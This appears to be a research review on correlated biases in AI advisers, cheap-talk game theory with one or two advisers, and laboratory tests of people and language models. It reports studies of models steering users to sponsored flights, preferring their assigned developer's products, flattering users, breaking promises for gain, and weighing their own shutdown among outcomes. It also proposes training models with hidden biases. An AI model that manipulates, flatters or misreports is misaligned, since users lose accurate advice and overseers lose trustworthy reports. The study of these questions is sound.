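With ρ = 0.59, thirty models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and averaging any number of models cannot bring the typical error below 77 per cent of a single model's. In this study, models from the same family were no more alike than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, averaging these three models would reduce the typical error by about 8 per cent. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

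These are errors of knowledge, so they don't show that the models would push a user in the same direction. Ratings that call for judgement come closer to showing that. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants suited various jobs, and the models' departures from human ratings were correlated at about 0.65, even across companies. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models rated transcripts of school lessons and agreed more with each other than with expert raters. They seemed to share an idea of good teaching that the experts didn't hold.

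### What comparing the answers can't reveal

A user who suspects bias might consult several systems and look for disagreements. This can reveal how the systems' biases differ, but not which biases they share.

Suppose each of three systems reports the action it considers best, which is the state plus its bias. The true state is (4, 1), and all three biases include a shared component of (1, 1).

| | Bias | Shared part | Own part | Report |
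|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (6, 2) |
| System 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (4, 3) |
| System 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (5, 1) |

The user sees only the last column. Subtracting system 2's report from system 1's gives (2, −1), the difference between their biases. The state cancels out, but so does the shared part of the biases. The same happens with every other pair.

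The user might therefore conclude that the state is (5, 2), the average of the reports, and that the biases are just the systems' own parts. This would fit the reports perfectly, but so would other conclusions, because adding any vector c to the state and subtracting it from every bias leaves all the reports unchanged. Asking more questions doesn't help, because each question brings a new unknown state, and the same c can be added to all of them. Adding a fourth system doesn't help either, because its report comes with another unknown bias.

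The mistaken account would mislead a user of either method. All three systems would welcome an increase in both coordinates, so no weighted average of their biases is zero. That account makes the biases average to zero, so the convex hull condition seems to hold. A user of Battaglini's construction would think that system 1 had a bias of (1, 0) and would trust it to report the second coordinate, which it actually wants to be too high by 1.

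If models' biases are measured from the models' own average, they will always balance out, even if they all lean the same way. Comparing models only with each other can therefore make them look more diverse than they are. Two of Collina and colleagues' tests instead compare models with people's own answers.

A single question with a known answer is enough to determine all three biases if they are constant and the reports contain no other errors. If the user learns that the state was (4, 1), subtracting it from each report gives that system's bias. Knowing one system's bias would also be enough, because comparing the reports then gives the other two. If each report also contains a random error, the user needs more known answers. With a hundred, the uncertainty about each bias falls to a tenth of the typical error.

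Kim and colleagues used one model's answers, instead of an answer key, to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Researchers may have no correct answers to check a model against on questions of value, but they sometimes know how two of its answers should be related. If two people describe the same quarrel to a model in separate conversations and it tells each of them that they aren't at fault, something is wrong no matter who started it. Such tests can reveal a bias that every model has, but only if the bias responds to whatever the researchers changed.

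### Measuring one bias at a time

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, measured bias towards sponsors. Their instructions encouraged but did not require a travel assistant to favour certain airlines. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost about half as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. All the models leaned towards the sponsor, but the test couldn't have shown a lean the other way, since the rate can't fall below zero. Even with the same lean, assistants on two booking sites with different sponsors would steer users towards different airlines.

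A model's bias towards a developer's products depends partly on which system the model is told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini that they were one system or the other, then had them assess job candidates or software associated with each. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity. A company that puts its own name on another developer's model might therefore change the direction of this bias with a line of instructions.

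Nearly all AI models tend to agree with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 everyday choices, such as what to call a cat. When the user said they had already settled on an option, agreement that it was the better one rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the models. The direction of this bias depends on what the user prefers. Someone who tells ten systems the same preference biases all ten towards it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the option is better.

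Replications and follow-up tests show how much such measurements can vary. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with twelve models, including two from the original study. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same personal conflicts to four chatbots through both the programmers' interface and the public apps.

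| What the researchers measured | In one setting | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro recommends the sponsored flight | 74% (well-off user) | 27% (poorer user) |
| GPT-4o recommends the sponsored flight | 71% (original study) | 45% (replication) |
| Ten open models recommend the sponsored flight | 47% (ordinary request) | 1% (user first asks for a neutral comparison table) |
| DeepSeek tells both sides of a conflict that they aren't at fault | 82% (programmers' interface) | 43% (public app) |
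| Effect on agreement of adding "right?", average of over 100 models | −1 point (both options named) | −17 points ("Should I go with Luna?") |

Maier and colleagues think that OpenAI probably changed GPT-4o between the two studies. They also found that the measurement can fail. In their first attempt, the model that graded the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 5 per cent instead of roughly 65.

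In Klem and Peters's study, every chatbot except DeepSeek was more sycophantic overall in its public app than through the programmers' interface. ChatGPT's rate, for example, was 82 per cent in the app and 64 per cent through the interface. Most researchers test the programmers' interface, so they may underestimate the bias that ordinary users face. Klem and Peters also point out that two well-known tests of sycophancy rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini is the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least on a test of flattering people about their conduct. Sycophancy therefore has several dimensions, and a model's bias on one is a poor guide to its bias on another.

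### What stays stable

Some features of these biases are more stable than their size. In Parikh's study of agreement, different wording greatly changed the average effect of "right?", but the models' ranking stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.56 between wordings. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each named its favourite brand in at least 70 per cent of answers to repeated questions.

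*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured models' trade-offs in different contexts. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or preventing their own shutdown, both in answer to a bare question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times.

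This is a serious problem for any method that relies on exact rates. For example, an error of 1 per cent could make the news network's comparisons worthless. In two dimensions, changing the rate by a factor of 2.47 can turn the direction in which an adviser's utility rises by up to 25 degrees, and changing it by a factor of 3.68 can turn that direction by up to 35 degrees. A method that needs only a range of possible directions, like the bias cones of Meyer and colleagues, could still work with that much uncertainty if the feasible set had a suitable shape.

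A change of context can also shift all the models in the same direction. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. Relative to its own average, each of the five models was more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script and to richer countries when answering a bare question. Comparing the models within one context would not reveal this shift, and a correction based on known answers in one context might be wrong in another.

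Other systems' answers are part of the context too. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told copies of a model which of two opinions their peers held and asked them to choose one. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the formula

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the majority for the first opinion, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. The model is indifferent when m = −h, so a bias of 0.3 is just offset by a majority of 65 to 35 on the other side. For more than 60 per cent of the topics, a group of copies of Google's Gemma 3 could get stuck on the opinion that the model's own bias opposed. Systems that read each other's answers may therefore lose the differences that made it worthwhile to consult more than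 one.

### How much diversity is enough

The optimistic view is that AI systems' biases differ because developers write different specifications, use different data and sell different products. Evidence for this includes the company differences that Zhang and colleagues found, the varied clinical priorities, and the contrast between Anthropic's models and others on which assistant to recommend. On this view, a shared component of bias does little harm as long as each system also has a substantial component of its own.

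That is a reasonable position if the user relies on Battaglini's construction, which needs only biases that aren't close to parallel. We can roughly treat the correlation between two models' preferences as the cosine of the angle between their biases. The correlation of 0.79 that Wang and colleagues found for question types would then correspond to an angle of 38 degrees. At that angle, an adviser's observation error becomes 1.6 times as large in the action, which is undesirable but tolerable. The user would still have to know the directions of both biases, including the part that comparing the models can't reveal.

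The same figures would be fatal to the convex hull condition. The squared length of a weighted average of biases is the sum, over all pairs of systems i and j, of

w_i w_j (b_i · b_j),

including each system paired with itself. If no two biases are more than 90 degrees apart, none of these terms is negative, and the terms for each system paired with itself are positive wherever the weight is. The sum can't be zero, so the biases can't balance, however many systems there are. If the biases are equally long and every pair has a cosine of 0.79, even the average of an unlimited number of them is 89 per cent as long as a single bias. Ordinary variety among systems that mostly lean the same way therefore doesn't meet the condition.

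The clinical study does not settle this, because models' priorities can differ from each other and stay within the range of physicians' priorities, yet all differ from a particular patient's in the same direction.

None of these studies makes all the measurements needed to settle the question. Researchers would have to measure the biases of several developers' models on the same dimensions, against what users would choose with full information, and in the apps and contexts where people ask for advice. If some models' biases were more than 90 degrees apart and some weighted average of the biases were close to zero, the conditions for useful competition would be met. If the angles were all smaller but still wide, and stayed much the same across contexts, a user could hope to learn from Battaglini's method but not from competition alone.

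## Whether people and language models talk as the theory predicts

In equilibrium, advisers send the message that serves them best, and decision-makers draw the right conclusion from it. Laboratory experiments show how closely people match this behavior, and researchers have recently begun to test language models too.

### Two advisers and four possible states

Lai and colleagues turned Battaglini's construction into a game with four equally likely states, each combining left or right with up or down. Two advisers see the state and each sends a message to a decision-maker, who chooses one of four actions. The 492 participants, all students in Taiwan, kept the same role for 50 rounds but changed partners. The results below come from the last 30 rounds.

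In the basic version, these are the payoffs when the state is left and up:

| Action | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Adviser 1 wants the decision-maker to go down but agrees that left is better than right. Adviser 2 wants the decision-maker to go right but agrees that up is better than down. In the fully revealing equilibrium, adviser 1 therefore tells the truth about left or right, and adviser 2 tells the truth about up or down. With only one adviser, the decision-maker can choose correctly half the time in the most informative equilibrium, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing.

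| Version of the game | Correct choices in equilibrium | Correct choices by students |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, basic payoffs | 50% | 39% |
| One adviser, closer interests | 50% | 45% |
| Two advisers, basic payoffs | 100% | 48% |
| Two advisers, adviser 1 reports a diagonal | 100% | 46% |
| Two advisers, closer interests | 100% | 73% |
| Two advisers, basic payoffs, two messages each | 100% | 84% |
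| Two advisers, diagonal, two messages each | 100% | 84% |
| Two advisers, two messages each, three states | 100% | 67% |

A second adviser helped, but in the basic version it helped much less than the theory predicts. The difficulty came from states in which an adviser's favourite action differs from the decision-maker's on both dimensions. When the state is left and down, for example, adviser 1 gets 20 for the correct action but 60 for right and up. Telling the truth is then the better choice for adviser 1 only if adviser 2 is at least 69 per cent likely to tell the truth too. In the version with closer interests, each adviser does best by telling the truth about its own dimension whatever the other does, and students did much better.

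The number of available messages mattered even more. In the versions with four messages, each adviser recommended a complete action, so the two could contradict each other. When the state was left and down, adviser 1 recommended its own favourite, right and up, 47 per cent of the time and the correct action only 26 per cent. A decision-maker who followed the construction would take "right" from adviser 1 and "down" from adviser 2, which would leave adviser 1 with nothing. But when adviser 2 recommended left and down, decision-makers did this only 52 per cent of the time and chose adviser 1's favourite 33 per cent of the time. Adviser 1 therefore earned about as much by recommending its favourite as by telling the truth, 21.2 points on average against 21.3.

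With two messages, each adviser could speak only about its own dimension. Adviser 1 then told the truth 89 per cent of the time in the same state, and decision-makers followed the combined advice at least 91 per cent of the time. In theory the extra messages make no difference, because the decision-maker can ignore half of each recommendation, but people found that hard to do and the advisers took advantage of it.

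The last version removed the state right and down. If adviser 1 says "right" and adviser 2 says "down", the decision-maker knows that at least one of them lied. Ambrus and Takahashi identified this problem for cases where options are limited. To deter lies, the decision-maker would have to respond to these messages by choosing left and up at least 80 per cent of the time, although that is the correct action only if both advisers lied. Students chose it 21 per cent of the time. At the end, the researchers asked decision-makers which state such a pair of messages indicated, and none said left and up. Adviser 1's honesty in the left and down state fell from 89 to 40 per cent. Battaglini was therefore right to doubt equilibria that rely on implausible beliefs, at least for these students.

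### When the biases don't line up with the questions

In the basic game, each adviser agrees with the decision-maker on one dimension of the decision. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders: An experiment*, tested what happens when each adviser is biased on both dimensions. The state was a position on each of two circles, with 360 positions per circle, so reports could not point outside the feasible set. The two biases were always at right angles to each other, each was about 60 degrees in size, and the decision-maker saw both on the screen.

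| Adviser 1's bias | Adviser 2's bias | Share of the possible gain from advice |
|---|---|---|
| (0°, 60°) | (60°, 0°) | 77% |
| (−30°, 50°) | (50°, 30°) | 56% |
| (−45°, 45°) | (45°, 45°) | 39% |

On this scale, babbling scores zero and full revelation scores 100 per cent. In theory, rotating the biases makes no difference. In the first version, decision-makers found the exact state, one of 129,600 possibilities, in 58 of 240 rounds. In the two rotated versions combined, they found it in one of 665 rounds.

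The advisers behaved roughly as the theory allows. Most exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, and on average their reports were close to their own ideal points. Full revelation is still possible when advisers exaggerate like this. Suppose the state is (100, 100) in the third version, and the advisers report (70, 130) and (150, 150). The decision-maker knows the direction in which each adviser exaggerated, but not by how much. The state must therefore lie on both the line through (70, 130) in the direction (−1, 1) and the line through (150, 150) in the direction (1, 1), which cross at (100, 100).

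Most decision-makers instead treated the circles as two separate problems. On the first circle, where the biases are opposed, they tended to average the reports, which gives 110 in this example. On the second, where both advisers want a higher number, they often took the lower report and subtracted the bias, which gives 85. Both methods are sensible within a single circle, but they ignore what the reports about one circle reveal about exaggeration on the other. The best response in this version gives that information a weight of one half, but the students gave it a weight close to zero.

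The advisers' reports were also less regular in the rotated versions. In the third, a decision-maker who combined the actual reports as the theory prescribes would have scored 72 per cent. Irregular reports therefore lowered the score by 28 points, and the way decision-makers combined them lowered it by another 33.

In Lai and colleagues' diagonal version, people also have to combine information across dimensions, but with two messages it worked as well as the basic version. Adviser 1 narrows the four actions to two, and adviser 2 rules out one of those. People seem able to combine answers by simple elimination, but not when they have to infer how much each adviser has exaggerated. Vespa and Wilson suggest that a decision-maker who can choose how to frame the issues should frame them so that each adviser is unbiased on one.

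### Comparisons and competition in the laboratory

The theory of comparative statements by a single adviser has fared better. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2019) tested a game much like the one in which a seller says which of two products is better. An expert recommends one of two actions that both benefit the expert, and the decision-maker can also choose an outside option that doesn't. When the payoffs were similar enough, recommendations made decision-makers less likely to choose the outside option, as the theory predicts. When the expert gained more from one action, decision-makers partly discounted recommendations for it.

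Chung and Harbaugh found that advice got worse when the decision-maker was unsure of the expert's motives. Biased experts lied even more, and unbiased experts recommended the action that biased experts did not favour, to be more persuasive. Even experts whom the decision-maker knew to be unbiased leaned towards whatever the decision-maker already favoured. Most participants also showed a limited aversion to lying. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's defence of comparisons by extremely biased advisers relies on such an aversion outweighing a small temptation to lie.

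*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, found that decision-makers learned no more from two advisers with conflicting interests and the same information than from one. Misreporting cost the advisers money, so this wasn't pure cheap talk. The advisers conveyed less information than the most informative equilibrium predicts, and they spent more on misreporting than they gained from persuasion.

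In the standard game with one adviser and one number, advisers usually tell the truth more than equilibrium predicts and decision-makers believe them too readily, according to Vespa and Wilson's review of earlier experiments.

### What language models do with an assigned bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser in this standard game. Each prompt told the model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a short message. The researchers used 200 states for each combination of bias and wording and logged 39,569 calls. They measured how much of the uncertainty about the state each message removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The table compares their results with the most informative equilibrium. The last column shows the user's error if the model reports exactly the state plus the bias and the user believes it.

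| Bias | Information in equilibrium | Information from models | Squared error in equilibrium | Squared error if the user believes the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages. As the theory predicts, the other models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, but they always conveyed far more information than equilibrium allows.

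The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias instead of naming an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A listener who knows the bias, or has worked it out from questions with known answers, can subtract it to recover the true value exactly.

In the theory, full revelation can't be an equilibrium because exaggeration would escalate. The models took only the first step of that escalation. They behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or told that honesty was important.

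As the table shows, even a user who believes every report does better than they would in equilibrium. Believing every report has the same effect as letting the adviser choose the action.

### What changed when the models knew the equilibrium

In another set of prompts, the researchers told the models that the equilibrium divides the range into intervals, and how many there should be. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could then often state a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four older models without this kind of reasoning almost never did.

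Some of this may be recall, because the formula for the intervals is standard and probably in the training data. To check, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 usually produced labels that fitted the false number, such as "Interval 9".

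The hint lowered the models' own payoffs in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. This happened because the listener was a statistical decoder fitted to each model's messages, so its reading of them was always correct on average. With such a listener, an adviser with squared losses does best by disclosing everything, just as it does when it commits to a rule in advance. The benchmark therefore doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoffs.

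The researchers nearly published the opposite conclusion about the models' abilities because their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from that number to the state. This works when every message is a plain number. But with the hint, one message might read "Interval 7" and another might say that the state lies between 0.51 and 0.74, so the decoder treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated intervals from the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 per cent of its messages, but the decoder classified it as using only two intervals, with an information score of 0.17.

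An adviser can look uninformative simply because the method for reading its messages is wrong. The corrected decoder, which handles plain numbers, intervals and labels separately, found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The researchers also checked the text of each message directly against the equilibrium intervals, without fitting anything.

### Advisers that learn from rewards

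The models in the benchmark received their bias in a prompt. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) instead analysed an adviser that learns what to say from its rewards. One of their examples is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. The adviser uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the payoff from sending each message in each state. The adviser mostly sends the message with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. The decision-maker knows the adviser's current rule and responds as well as possible.

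If both sides want the same action, every stable outcome in the baseline case achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication, even if the algorithm starts with meaningless messages. The random experiments can prevent full revelation. Since any message might be an experiment, the decision-maker chooses actions closer to the average. The algorithm then learns to exaggerate to compensate, and messages about the most extreme states merge.

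If the algorithm's ideal action is higher than the decision-maker's, no outcome is stable, not even the interval equilibria. In simulations, the algorithm typically sends one message for all states above some threshold and a different message for almost every state below it, but the meanings of these messages keep changing. Suppose the states 0.4 and 0.5 have different messages. In state 0.4, the algorithm learns to send the message for 0.5 because the resulting action gives it a higher payoff. The decision-maker notices that this message now comes from lower states too and responds with a lower action, so in state 0.5 the algorithm switches to the message for a higher state. At any moment the messages are still highly informative, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium.

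This result depends on the decision-maker keeping up with every change. A user who still relied on what the algorithm's messages meant last month would misread its current ones. Calvano and colleagues also acknowledge that tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every pair of state and message, is much simpler than the systems in use. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which the adviser and the decision-maker both learn, and the adviser again conveys a lot of information.

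### Are the models honest, or just playing a role?

The benchmark may show that current models are easier to use than the theory suggests. They reveal nearly everything despite a stated conflict of interest, and telling them to be selfish hardly changes that. People also tend to reveal more than equilibrium predicts in the same game, so the result isn't peculiar to one model or prompt.

Calling this honesty is an overstatement, though, because most reports were false when the bias was positive. They were informative only because they were numbers that were off by the same amount every time, so the error could be corrected. A recommendation between two options often can't be corrected this way. If a travel assistant adds a fixed bonus to the sponsored flight's score when it compares two flights, a user who hears that the sponsored flight is better can't tell whether it would have won without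 the bonus.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested frontier models in six games with groups of three to five agents and found that they readily broke public promises for their own benefit. Promising to do something differs from reporting a fact, but this finding makes it less likely that a general commitment to honesty explains the benchmark results.

The models may instead have just been doing what the prompt suggested. It gave them the state and the bias as two numbers and described them as wanting the sum, so they reported the sum. A model isn't given a number for a bias it acquires in training. That bias may also vary with the context, as the trade-off rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured do, in which case a user couldn't remove it by subtracting a constant.

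This second reading is more convincing for the biases that matter most in practice. The benchmark is good evidence that models don't spontaneously become vague to protect an interest assigned by a prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether trained biases are regular enough to undo. The analysis of Q-learning is somewhat reassuring because an adviser that learned from rewards also revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but the adviser's messages didn't keep a fixed meaning.

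### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested language models as cheap talk advisers with two dimensions or two advisers. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) examines messages between models, but in repeated games of conflict and coordination. According to that paper, researchers are still studying whether models over-communicate and misjudge biased messages as people do.

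The missing experiment could use the biases from the earlier example of Battaglini's construction, (2, 1) and (1, −1). Two models would act as advisers. Each would see the state and both biases, then name a point without seeing the other's answer. The researchers would draw a new state each round from a wide range and let the decision-maker choose any point, so that every pair of reports would be possible. As in the earlier example, the decision-maker would take the multiple of (1, −2) from adviser 1's report and the multiple of (1, 1) from adviser 2's.

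Suppose the state is (4, 1). Strategic advisers would name points that gave the multiples 1 and 3, and the decision-maker would choose (4, 1). If the models just added their biases to the state, they would name (6, 2) and (5, 0), which would give the multiples 1.33 and 3.33, and the decision-maker would choose (4.67, 0.67). With biases at right angles, both kinds of behaviour would lead to the correct action, so the experiment needs other angles. Vespa and Wilson used only right angles, and they note that the same question remains open for people.

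A second treatment would test whether models exploit a listener when doing so raises their payoffs. The decision-maker would assume that each adviser exaggerates in the direction of its own bias, draw a line through each report in that direction, and choose the point where the two lines cross. If the models simply added their biases, this rule would recover (4, 1) exactly. But adviser 1 could gain by shifting its report so that the lines crossed at (4.5, 0.5), which is closer to its ideal. The researchers would tell the models the rule and let them play many rounds with feedback on their payoffs. Unlike the existing benchmark, this treatment would give the models a reason to stop simply adding their biases.

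A treatment with one adviser could test Levy and Razin's claim that a large conflict on one dimension can stop an adviser from conveying information about a related dimension. The adviser would report on x, where it has no bias, and on z, where the best guess given x is 0.1 times x. As its bias on z rose from 50 to 500, a strategic adviser would stop conveying anything about x, while a model that just added its bias to the true values would still report x correctly.

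The researchers would then repeat all three treatments with models that had acquired their biases in training. They could reward copies of a model for moving the decision-maker's action towards the state plus a chosen bias vector, and leave the bias out of the prompt. Comparing the trained models' reports with the true states would show whether every report was off by the same vector or the error changed with the state and the wording of the question.
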